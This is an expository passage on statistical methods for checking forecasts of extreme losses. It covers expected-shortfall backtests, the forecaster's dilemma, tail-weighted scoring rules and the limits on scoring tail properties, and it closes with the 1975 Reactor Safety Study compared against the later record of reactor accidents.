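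Their answer was a test that tolerates an imperfect VaR. Each day the supervisor calculates e − C, the ES forecast minus the adjusted loss, and averages the results over the year. If both forecasts are right, the average tends to zero. If the VaR forecast is wrong in either direction, C is larger on average than the true ES, which lowers the test result. The test can therefore be too harsh on a bank with a poor VaR forecast, but on average a wrong VaR never hides an ES forecast that is too low. Acerbi and Szekely call it a ridge backtest, because a climber who strays off a ridge to either side always ends up lower. The effect of a wrong VaR is also small. For the invented bank, a VaR forecast 10% too low or too high shifts the average of C by only about 2%, compared with the 44% and 33% above.

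This protection works only against understatement, because a wrong VaR can make an excessive ES forecast look accurate.

The ridge test also measures the size of an error, which the VaR test cannot do. If breaches occur twice as often as they should, the true VaR is higher than the forecast, but the gap could be $10,000 or $1 billion. In the ridge test, if the VaR forecast is about right, the average of C minus the ES forecast estimates how much the bank has understated its ES, in dollars. The estimate is imprecise. For the invented bank, C has a standard deviation of about $3.2 million a day, so a full year of data determines an ES of $2.34 million only to within about $0.4 million either way. Heavier tails widen the range.

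### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

The betting method of Ruodu Wang and his two co-authors, which the previous section described for VaR, has an ES version that takes account of how large the breaches are. It is called e-backtesting. The supervisor again starts with an imaginary $1, and stakes a share λ of the current total each day. For every dollar staked, the bet pays

(excess of y over v) / ((1 − α) × (e − v)).

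The numerator of the payout is the amount by which the loss exceeded the VaR forecast. The denominator is the average excess that the bank's two forecasts imply, counting days without an excess as zero. If the VaR is right and the ES is not too low, a dollar staked returns at most a dollar on average. If the ES is too low, the average return is more than a dollar. The supervisor stakes a fraction λ of their wealth each day, which multiplies that wealth by 1 − λ + λ × payout.

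For the invented bank at the 97.5% level, a 1% stake shrinks wealth by 1% on every ordinary day. If the loss equals the ES, $2.34 million, the bet pays 40 times the stake and wealth is multiplied by 1.39. A loss of $3 million multiplies wealth by about 2.1, and a loss of $10 million by about 9.5. In the simple VaR version, the bet would have paid the same amount for all three losses.

If the bank's VaR forecasts are right and its ES forecasts are never too low, the supervisor's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, as in the VaR version, and at most a one in nine chance of ever reaching $9. An ordinary test repeated every day, by contrast, would eventually raise a false alarm. These limits come from an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. They require no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution and hold even if losses on different days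 depend on each other.

The supervisor can choose the stake by any rule that uses only past information. The usual rule is to pick the stake that would have made wealth grow fastest so far. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, simulated such rules for 99% forecasts over at most 1,000 trading days, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. The table shows how often wealth reached two thresholds when the supervisor set the stake using the whole record or only the last 50 days.

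| Error in the forecasts | Reaches $3.50, whole record | Reaches $20, whole record | Reaches $3.50, last 50 days | Reaches $20, last 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR and ES too low by half a standard deviation every day | 99.7% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 91.9% |
| Constant forecasts while volatility rises and falls | 35.7% | 2.8% | 65.4% | 18.8% |
| Erratic forecasts, with ES too low on one day in four | 29.7% | 3.0% | 27.6% | 3.5% |

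The test almost always detects a large, constant error within four years. In the middle row, the bank understates its risk on about 40% of days, in long runs, and the test usually misses this at the stricter threshold. Learning from recent days helps because the supervisor bets heavily during a bad run and stops soon after it ends. A lower threshold catches more errors, but at $3.50 the guaranteed limit on false alarms rises to 29%. Oestmann and Dickhaus note that the guaranteed limit covers worst-case distributions that seldom occur in practice, so the test is often very conservative at a threshold of $20.

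They also derive approximate lower limits on the number of days the method needs. They assume that the VaR is always right and that the bank understates the gap between VaR and ES by some factor, and they treat each day as a yes-or-no event. For a similar calculation, suppose the invented bank reports an ES of $2.15 million instead of $2.34 million, which is only 8% too low but halves the gap. A supervisor who knew the size of the error in advance would stake about 1.3% a day, and wealth would typically grow by about 0.5% a day. Reaching $20 would take at least about 610 trading days, or nearly two and a half years. If the gap were halved at the 99% level, it would take at least about 1,540 days, or six years. Real supervisors need longer because breaches vary in size and they don't know the best stake.

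### Testing ES without a VaR forecast

Because ES is not elicitable alone, e-backtesting's guarantee requires the bank's VaR forecast to be exactly right. If the VaR is wrong, the adjusted loss C is too large on average, the bet becomes favourable, and evidence can build up against a bank whose ES is perfectly accurate. The same problem arises if the supervisor replaces the bank's VaR with its own estimate from past data. Wang and co-authors proved that no payout based only on one day's loss and ES forecast can be fair whenever the forecast is high enough and favourable whenever it is too low.

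In October 2026, *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) described a way round this that uses the whole series of losses. In the test, many imaginary bettors follow the same staking rule, each with a different belief about the VaR. The supervisor raises the alarm only when the poorest bettor has reached $20. One bettor believes the true VaR, and if the bank's ES forecasts are adequate, that bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The poorest bettor can never have more than that one, so the chance of a false alarm is also at most 5%.

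The method needs extra assumptions to limit the bettors to a plausible range. The simpler version assumes that losses on different days are independent and follow one unchanging distribution, and that the ES forecast stays constant. It uses an initial stretch of losses to find a lower limit for the VaR. Wang and Yu consider this version impractical for finance and include it to build intuition. The other version lets the average loss and volatility change from day to day according to a standard formula, AR-GARCH, in which both depend on recent losses. The bettors then differ in their beliefs about the formula's settings as well as the VaR. After adjustment for the changing average and volatility, the VaR must stay constant throughout the monitoring period, and the ES forecast must exceed it by a small fixed margin.

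This method detects understatement more slowly because evidence grows at the pace of the poorest bettor. Wealth never exceeds what a supervisor who knew the true VaR would have had, and it can be much less. Wang and Yu proved that if the supervisor knows the formula's settings but not the VaR, a test with a small constant stake will eventually detect a constant understatement with near certainty, but the proof gives no bound on how long this takes. When they applied the method to daily losses on the NASDAQ index, they first ran the formula through 700 losses from before the initial calibration period to reduce the influence of its starting values.

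### The need for a long record of losses

All of these methods assume a long series of forecasts, each followed by a fully measured loss. Daily trading provides this, but with one outcome a year, detecting a halved gap would take at least 610 years instead of at least 610 trading days.

Without breaches, the tests provide almost no information about ES. A correct 97.5% VaR has a 60% chance of no breaches over 20 years. If there are none, every ratio in the Z test is zero, so Z equals 1 whether the ES forecast was a thousand deaths or a billion.

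The joint score does depend on ES in quiet years, but it favours the lower forecast. The two forecasters in the table of the first section both put the 99% VaR at 1,000 deaths a year. The first gives 8 billion deaths a chance of 1 in 10,000 and reports an ES of about 80.5 million. The second excludes that outcome and reports 500,500. In a year with no deaths, the first gets a penalty of about 18.2 and the second about 13.1. In a year with 1 million deaths, the second's penalty is about 193 points higher than the first's. That cancels the lead the second builds up over only 38 quiet years, and both forecasters expect a year that bad or worse about once in two centuries. Even if the first forecaster is right, the second has about a 98% chance of having the lower total penalty after 100 years.

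## Forecasters judged after a disaster: what scores can say about the extreme tail

The scores in the previous two sections apply to every day of a record, and most of those days are quiet. Outside banking, people tend to examine a forecast only after something terrible has happened. In 2009 an earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people. Prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial for failing to warn the public, and in October 2012 a court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The Supreme Court in Rome acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, by contrast, journalists sought out the economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior foresight.

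*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses both cases to introduce the problem in its title. If critics score forecasters only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy, and a skilful forecaster has to choose between being honest and looking good.

### Scoring only the extreme cases

Their simulation shows how this happens. Each of 10,000 outcomes was the sum of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and random noise with twice the variance of that part. The outcomes had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The perfect forecaster reported the knowable part, the unconditional forecaster always reported 0, and the extremist reported the knowable part plus 2.5.

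| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecaster's over all outcomes, yet it is the smallest of the three forecasters' errors over the largest 5%. These outcomes average about 2.06, but their knowable part averages only 0.69, so most of them were large partly because of luck. The perfect forecaster is therefore about 1.4 too low on average in these cases, while the extremist is only about 1.1 too high.

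In the four-branch example of the first section, 1 million deaths have a yearly probability of 0.0049 and 8 billion deaths a probability of 0.0001. Suppose that critics score forecasts only in years with at least 1 million deaths. If they use squared error, the best single number to report is the average over those years, about 161 million deaths, instead of the true mean of about 805,000. If they score whole distributions, the best report gives 1 million deaths a probability of 98%, 8 billion a probability of 2%, and every other outcome zero. That report treats a disaster of at least 1 million deaths as certain, although the forecaster believes that 99.5% of years will pass without one.

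Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in real forecasts. They compared statistical models of quarterly US economic growth from 1985 to 2011 by scoring each model's full forecast distribution. For forecasts four quarters ahead, a model whose parameters and volatility could change over time had an average penalty of 0.329, against 0.359 for a simple model with constant volatility. In the roughly 10% of quarters when growth was below 0.1%, the simple model appeared better, with an average penalty of 0.870 against 0.970. When they scored only the highest inflation readings, all four models oddly seemed better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter.

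The effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the noise in the simulation was small, the perfect forecaster scored best even among the extreme cases, because a forecaster who can see disasters coming has no need to exaggerate. Earthquakes and recessions are much less predictable than that. Lerch and colleagues also cite a 2010 study by Denrell and Fang, which found that economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey who were more accurate on extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

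### Keeping every case and weighting the tail

One remedy, recommended in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023), is to sort cases by forecast instead of by outcome. For financial crises, this means checking the calibration of every forecast, including those for years without a crisis. Sorting by outcome makes even perfect forecasts look wrong. A shop that looks only at products that sold nothing on a given day will find only overestimates among its errors, because no sales forecast is below zero.

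Sorting by forecast works for checking one forecaster's calibration, but rivals can exploit it when it decides which cases count in a comparison. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems only in hours when system A forecasts at least 20 mm. System A's developers can then avoid the comparison by capping its forecasts at 19.9 mm.

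A threshold-weighted score avoids both problems because it uses every case. It starts from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for whole distributions. For each possible loss z, the CRPS calculates the Brier penalty for the stated probability that the loss will be at most z, then adds up the penalties over all values of z. The threshold-weighted version adds up only the penalties for values of z above a threshold chosen in advance. Each Brier penalty is lowest on average for an honest forecaster, so their sum is too. Years without a disaster also count, so a forecaster who gave a high probability to a disaster in such a year is penalized.

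In the simulation, scoring only the top 5% of outcomes gave the extremist a better average CRPS than the perfect forecaster, 0.79 against 0.96 (lower is better). With threshold weighting, the perfect forecaster did better, scoring 0.018 against the extremist's 0.575. Threshold weighting also put the flexible model of US growth back in the lead at four quarters ahead, with 0.062 against 0.068.

Taggart found a similar remedy for single-number forecasts. He splits squared error into two parts, one for outcomes below a threshold and one for outcomes above it, and the true mean is a best forecast under each part. For rainfall with a threshold of 20 mm, the upper part gives no penalty if both the forecast and the outcome are below 20 mm, and the ordinary squared error if both are above. A forecast of 15 mm followed by 25 mm of rain gets a penalty of 25, and a forecast of 25 mm followed by 15 mm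 gets 75.

This threefold difference between false alarms and misses matters in practice. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI weather models with a leading European physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do best when the evaluation counted only the records that occurred, while the AI models generally did better under weighted scores. The AI models forecast records too rarely and mostly lost points through misses. The physics-based model forecast them more often and lost points through false alarms, which an evaluation limited to observed records ignores. However, Taggart's score arguably favours the AI models, because it targets the mean, which squared-error training also teaches an AI model to predict. Neither ranking shows which forecasts would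 be more useful to someone deciding whether to evacuate a town.

Weighting also fails when the threshold is so high that no observed loss exceeds it. Lerch and colleagues point out that the score then depends only on the probability each forecaster gave to the region above the threshold, so the forecaster with the lighter tail scores better. Suppose the threshold in the four-branch example is 1 million deaths, and one forecaster states the true distribution while another moves the probability of the 8 billion branch to the 1 million branch. The CRPS has the same units as the loss, in this case deaths. In every year with 1 million deaths or fewer, the true distribution gets a penalty of 80 and the altered one gets zero. The true distribution scores better only in a year with 8 billion deaths, by about 1.6 million. Its expected penalty is lower by 80 a year, out of about 800,000.

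### Features of the tail that no score can target

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that for many features of the extreme tail, no score can solve this problem. Their proof covers what they call max-functionals, which are features whose value for any mixture of two distributions is the larger of the two distributions' values. The largest possible loss is the simplest example. If one distribution allows at most 1 million deaths and another allows 8 billion, every mixture of them allows 8 billion, even if the second has a weight of one in a trillion.

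The example statisticians use most is the extreme value index, which measures how slowly a tail thins out. It comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest observed losses to larger ones. In a heavy tail with index γ, the probability of a loss above x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−1/γ). A loss ten times as large is therefore about a hundred times rarer if γ is 0.5, but only about ten times rarer if γ is 1.

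Suppose that 99% of a mixture comes from a distribution in which the probability of exceeding x is 1/x², and 1% from one in which it is 1/x. The heavier part supplies about 9% of the probability of a loss above 10, half of the probability of a loss above 99, and 99% of the probability of a loss above 10,000. The mixture's tail index is therefore 1, the same as the heavier part's. A smaller positive weight on the heavier part would leave the index at 1, but the heavier part would dominate only at larger losses.

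The argument that ruled out a score for expected shortfall (ES) used two distributions with the same ES whose mixture had a different one. It cannot work for the largest loss, because any mixture of two distributions with the same largest loss also has that largest loss. Brehmer and Strokorb instead used two distributions with different largest losses. Call the four-branch distribution E, for extinction, and the altered version without the 8 billion branch N. Suppose some scoring function made the true largest loss the unique best forecast.

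1. Let D be the expected penalty for reporting 1 million minus the expected penalty for reporting 8 billion. Under N, the right answer is 1 million, so D is negative. Under E, the right answer is 8 billion, so D is positive.
2. In a mixture that gives E a weight of w, D equals w times its value under E plus 1 − w times its value under N. As w rises from 0 to 1, D moves in a straight line from a negative number to a positive one, so it is zero at some weight in between.
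3. At that weight the two reports do equally well. But the largest possible loss of the mixture is 8 billion, so reporting 8 billion should do strictly better. This is a contradiction, and no such scoring function exists.

At weights smaller than the one in step 2, D is negative, so reporting 1 million has a lower expected penalty than reporting 8 billion, even though 1 million is the wrong answer. This happens under any scoring function when the chance of the worst outcome is small enough.

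### Why companion quantities do not help

ES has the same defect on its own, but reporting it together with value-at-risk (VaR) fixes this, because among distributions with the same VaR, the ES of a mixture is a weighted average. The largest loss lacks this property. E and N both have a 99% VaR of 1,000 deaths, and so does every mixture of them, so the three steps above still hold even if everyone already agrees on the VaR.

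Brehmer and Strokorb showed that no finite list of companions, however long, can determine the largest loss. Suppose the largest loss could be calculated from ten other quantities, each elicitable by itself and each changing gradually as the weights of a mixture change. Take two distributions that agree on nine of the ten. As the weight moves from one distribution to the other, the tenth quantity passes through every value in between, while the largest loss of the mixture stays the same. The calculation therefore cannot depend on the tenth quantity, at least within some range. The same holds for the other nine, so within a small region of values the calculation always gives the same answer.

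Suppose we mix a tiny share of any other distribution into one from that region. The ten quantities hardly change, so the calculation still gives the same answer. But if the added distribution had a larger worst case, the true answer would jump. The calculation can therefore be right only if no distribution has a larger worst case than those in the region, which is false if losses have no upper limit. For a loss with a maximum that some distributions reach, such as a death toll capped by the world's population, the proof needs a further technical condition. Brehmer and Strokorb also thought they could relax the requirement that each companion be elicitable by itself, but did not pursue this.

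They were less pessimistic about practice. Risk managers usually want a high quantile or an ES, and use the extreme value index only to extrapolate to it. Both the quantile and the ES are easier to score than a max-functional. Still, the ES in the four-branch example depends almost entirely on a single branch at the far end, and forecasts of that branch are hard to score for a closely related reason.

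### Scoring the whole distribution

Anyone can calculate the largest loss, the extreme value index or the ES from a whole distribution, so applying a proper scoring rule to the distribution appears to avoid the theorem. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that it does not. For any proper scoring rule with finite expected penalties, they start with the true distribution G and a distribution F whose tail is heavier, then consider a forecaster who reports G with a small share w of F mixed in. The extra expected penalty for this forecaster is at most

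w/(1 − w) × (the extra penalty for reporting G if F were true).

The second factor does not depend on w, so shrinking w can make the extra penalty arbitrarily small. But the forecast keeps the extreme value index of F however small w becomes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) showed that using a collection of scoring rules does not solve this problem.

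In the four-branch example, the penalty for misreporting can be very small under the quadratic score, which extends the Brier score to several branches. The score adds up the squared gaps between each branch's stated probability and the outcome, counting the branch that occurs as 1 and the others as 0. The expected penalty for misreporting is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities. A forecaster who moves the 0.0001 from the 8 billion branch to the 1 million branch makes two errors of 0.0001, so the expected penalty is 2 × 0.0001², or 2 in 100 million, a year. The same change divides the 99% ES by about 160.

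The two numbers are so different because the quadratic score squares the misplaced probability and does not depend on how many people die in each branch, while ES multiplies the misplaced probability by the number of deaths and then divides by 0.01. If the last branch were 8 trillion deaths, the expected quadratic penalty for leaving it out would still be 2 in 100 million.

Larger stakes would not make the difference easier to detect, because multiplying every penalty by a billion multiplies both the average gap and its random variation by a billion. The yearly gap between the two forecasters' penalties has a standard deviation about 700 times its average. By the method used for the joint score in the previous section, a comparison would need roughly 3 million years of data for an 80% chance of finding the omission significantly worse. About 300 of those years would have 8 billion deaths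 each.

The logarithmic score is much harsher on a reported zero. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the branch that occurred, so the penalty is infinite if that probability was zero. The expected penalty is then infinite too, even if the branch has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. Reporting any positive probability, however small, keeps both finite. The table shows the expected penalty for several misreports, each of which moves probability between the last two branches.

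| Reported chance of 8 billion deaths (true chance 1 in 10,000) | 99% ES implied by the report | Added quadratic penalty, in billionths | Added logarithmic penalty, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 million | 1,620 | 764 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80.5 million | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 40.5 million | 5 | 20 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.3 million | 20 | 363 |
| Zero | 500,500 | 20 | infinite |

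Reporting the probability of 8 billion deaths as 1 in 1 million makes the ES about 62 times too low but adds less than 0.0004 to the expected logarithmic penalty. The quadratic score is nearly the same for this report as for a report of zero. The increase in the expected logarithmic penalty comes entirely from years in which 8 billion people die, when no one would be left to calculate the scores. In a year with no deaths or 1,000 deaths, the understated report gets the same logarithmic penalty as the true one, and in a year with 1 million deaths it gets a slightly lower one.

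### Methods that use the largest observed losses

Scores can test forecasts of some features of the tail if the data include enough large losses. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (2024) gives a strictly proper score for a VaR together with the whole distribution of losses beyond it. But the difference in score between the true forecast and a wrong one can still be as small as in the table.

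Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly instead of scoring it. Their occurrence check compares how often losses exceed a high threshold with how often the forecaster predicted they would. Their severity check compares each loss above the threshold with the distribution that the forecaster gave for such losses. If those distributions are right, about a tenth of the large losses should fall in the top tenth, and so on. A forecaster needs to pass both checks. Someone who overstates the probability of every large loss tenfold can still pass the severity check, because the forecast distribution of losses above the threshold is right. Conversely, in one of their examples, a forecaster passes the occurrence check by giving the correct probability of exceeding every threshold on average, but expects the large losses at the wrong times and greatly underestimates them when they come.

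Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, found a way to rank forecasts by their extreme value index despite Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem. They keep only the largest losses, divide each by the largest loss they left out, and score the ratios. For heavy tails, the ratios approach a Pareto distribution, a power law that depends only on the index. About 1% of the ratios should exceed 10 if the index is 0.5, and about 10% if it is 1, a difference that a proper scoring rule can detect with a moderate number of ratios. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the method scores the limiting distribution instead of the full forecast, and because its threshold rises as more data arrive. They used it to rank five models of injury claims in US car insurance, where large claims are plentiful.

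The method needs more data the farther out the heavy part of the tail begins. In the earlier mixture, which puts 1% of its weight on the heavier distribution, the threshold must reach 99 before that distribution accounts for half of the losses above it. About 1 loss in 5,000 is that large, so collecting 50 of them would take about 250,000 observations, and about half of those 50 would still come from the lighter distribution.

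## Reactor accident estimates and the operating record that followed

Car accidents produce enough large injury claims for statisticians to compare tail forecasts. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had no such data when the US Atomic Energy Commission asked him in 1972 to estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. By 1975, commercial reactors of the type he studied had run for a combined total of about 200 years, or 200 reactor-years, without any fuel melting.

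The commission's earlier probability estimate was little more than opinion. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 analysis for Congress calculated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. The commission polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around 1 in 1 million per reactor-year, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of that probability.

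Rasmussen's team of about 60 people estimated the probability and severity of a reactor disaster that had never happened, working out the probability from the failure rates of parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced the older commission before they finished, so the NRC published their results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. People can now compare the estimates with half a century of reactor operation.

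### From component failures to a death toll

Radioactive fuel gives off heat even after a reactor shuts down, so the core melts if every cooling system fails. The team used two kinds of diagram to estimate how often that would happen. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to pumps, valves, operator errors and maintenance mistakes that the team could assess from data or judgement. Some AI risk modellers have since borrowed these methods.

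The probability of each path through an event tree is the product of the probabilities along it. In one path for a pressurised-water reactor, the plant loses grid power (0.2 times a year), the backup system that supplies cooling water fails (a probability of 1.5 in 10,000), and nobody restores power within about an hour (a probability of 0.2). Multiplying these gives about 6 core melts per million reactor-years. In half of those cases, power returns in time to run the equipment that traps radioactive material inside the containment building. In the other half, the building bursts with a probability of about 0.6, so this path leads to a large release about twice per million reactor-years.

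Adding up all the paths gave a core-melt probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors the NRC expected to be operating by about 1980. To estimate deaths, the team ran 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population.

| Deaths within about a year of the accident | Yearly chance, one reactor | Yearly chance, 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
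| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 3,300, the largest number calculated | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

The average was 0.00003 early deaths per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, the 99% value-at-risk (VaR) is therefore zero deaths, and the 99% expected shortfall (ES) is 0.3.

These figures leave out deaths from cancer years later. For the largest accident, the team expected about 1,500 cancer deaths a year, mostly between 10 and 40 years afterwards. Over 30 years that is about 45,000 deaths, more than ten times the number of early deaths. But the executive summary compared only early deaths with those from earthquakes, air crashes and meteorites. The team put the uncertainty at a factor of five in either direction for its probabilities and a factor of four for the number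 of deaths.

### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a panel chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low. They were certain that the original team had greatly understated the uncertainty. They thought the team's factor of five was too small but had no time to work out a better one.

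One of the reviewers' main criticisms concerned common-cause failures, in which one problem disables several parts at once. The team had estimated the chance that three adjacent control rods, which stop the reaction, would all fail in a boiling-water reactor. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If rods failed independently, all three would fail 1 time in 1 trillion. If 1% of single failures had a cause that affected all three, they would fail together 1 time in 1 million. The team multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gave 1 in 1 billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind."

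Operating experience also suggested that the team had been too optimistic about control rods. During a test, operators of a US-designed reactor in Germany had found the whole shutdown system inoperable. From that one failure in 659 reactor-years, Lewis and colleagues calculated a failure probability four to five times higher than the team's. They also found errors that made the team's estimates too pessimistic, such as not allowing for operators who improvise during an accident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* drew on an earlier review for the Electric Power Research Institute, which US utilities fund. It estimated that the team's average probability was about 12 times too high and the stated error range 13 times too narrow.

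The panel disagreed about how much accidents that nobody had thought of would add to the risk. No one can list every path to a core melt, and some members had a "nagging uncertainty" that an important one would turn up. Others thought that missing paths would add at most a small multiple to the total, since several hundred reactor-years had produced few signs of them. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the probability was well below the limit set by experience. Lewis agreed in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the findings might be right but there was no way to measure whether they were.

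On 18 January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew any past endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and said it did not consider the estimate of overall risk reliable. It still supported wider use of the method, particularly for comparing designs and accident paths. It also required staff who compared nuclear risk with other risks to mention how hard it is to have confidence in risk estimates far lower than experience could support.

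### What a record without accidents can show

If an event has a yearly probability p and years are independent, the chance of N years without it is (1 − p)^N. An observer can reject a value of p at the 5% level if this chance is below 0.05, which requires

N > ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p for small p.

Showing that p is below 1% therefore takes 299 clean years, and by the same formula, showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes the 30,000 years mentioned in the first section. The upper limit after N clean years is about 3/N, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

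Rasmussen's team counted almost 2,000 reactor-years of commercial and military operation without an accident that affected the public, and took this to suggest a probability below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.5 in 1,000, about 30 times their core-melt estimate of 1 in 20,000. Most of those years came from naval reactors, which Lewis and colleagues thought might not be comparable to commercial ones. The 200 commercial reactor-years alone give a limit of 1.5%. It would have taken about 60,000 reactor-years without such an accident to show that the probability was below 1 in 20,000.

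A clean record is also weak evidence for choosing between low estimates. If the true probability is 1 in 20,000, the chance of 2,000 clean years is about 90%. If it is 1 in 20 million, the chance is 99.99%. So if two experts gave these figures, the record would be only slight evidence for the second figure over the first, although they differ by a factor of 1,000.

A hundred reactors produce 100 reactor-years of data every calendar year, but pooling that data assumes that the reactors are similar and that their accidents are independent. Rasmussen's team studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to the other 98.

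### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

In March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The main supply of cooling water stopped, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. US commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. The chance of a core melt in that time was about 2% at a probability of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 10% at five times that probability, the upper end of the stated range.

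The Three Mile Island accident cast doubt on the Rasmussen team's estimate of the total probability of a core melt, but not on their method. The team had identified small coolant leaks, sudden shutdowns and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not paying enough attention to them. The health effects were also in line with the team's forecast that a typical core melt would cause less than one early death. But their forecast of less than $1 million in property damage excluded damage to the plant itself, and cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion.

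The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, had a design that Rasmussen's team had not studied. Operators had disabled safety systems for a test. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and people still disagree about the number of later deaths. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and affected governments, projected up to 4,000 among the 600,000 people with the highest exposure. The epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and her colleagues projected about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065. Both numbers come from models of how radiation causes cancer, because researchers cannot distinguish most of these deaths from ordinary cancer deaths. Rasmussen's team had expected that even the largest accident they studied would probably cause too few extra cancer deaths to detect statistically. So the severity of an accident can remain an estimate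 even after it has happened.

At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off power from the grid and a tsunami flooded the backup generators. The cores of three boiling-water reactors melted. The team's event trees included the loss of both grid and backup power, but the team had judged the risk from tidal waves negligible. Power stayed off for days, and the tsunami disabled equipment at several reactors, whereas the team had calculated the risk for each reactor separately.

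Fukushima also exceeded the team's largest estimate of property damage, $14 billion (roughly $60 billion in 2016 prices), to which they gave a probability of 1 in 1 billion per reactor-year. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation, decontamination and waste storage at 13.5 trillion yen, about $120 billion, excluding the dismantling of the plant. The comparison is imperfect because the team used US sites and the Japanese figure covers three melted reactors. But a model that left out multi-reactor accidents could not have given this outcome a realistic probability.

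### Counting core melts

After Fukushima, several researchers estimated the core-melt rate directly from the operating record. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, counted 12 power reactors with at least partial melting, including early experimental designs. The atmospheric chemist Jos Lelieveld and two colleagues counted only the four reactors that melted at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The table compares their counts with two others, and its last column gives the chance of at least that many events if the rate were 1 in 20,000.

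| Events counted up to 2011 | Events | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reactors with some melting (Cochran) | 12 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,200 | practically zero |
| Reactors at Chernobyl and Fukushima (Lelieveld) | 4 | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 | 0.6% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one accident each | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 | 3.7% |
| Three Mile Island, US reactors only | 1 | about 3,600 | 1 in 3,600 | 16% |

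The observed rates are about 4 to 17 times the predicted rate. The last row is the closest to what Rasmussen's team set out to estimate, but it is also the weakest evidence against their estimate. Counting Fukushima as three independent meltdowns would overstate the evidence, because the same tsunami caused all three.

The timing of these estimates also matters. The researchers made them because an accident had just happened, which tends to push the rate up. The world's reactors have since run for roughly another 6,000 reactor-years without a core melt, so the rate for three accidents is now about 1 in 7,000 reactor-years. With so few events, the 95% range runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300, which includes the 1975 estimate and rates almost nine times as high.

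The estimate also depends on the statistical model. The economists Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used a model that gives recent years more weight, and found that Fukushima raised the expected probability of a meltdown in the following year tenfold. With a simple average, a third accident raises the estimate by only about half.

### Near misses as data

Accident-precursor analysis examines events that could have led to a core melt but did not. Lewis and colleagues urged the NRC to analyze such events with the methods of WASH-1400, and the NRC began doing so in 1979. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* points out, a risk study can also help judge how serious an actual fault was, such as a broken emergency pump.

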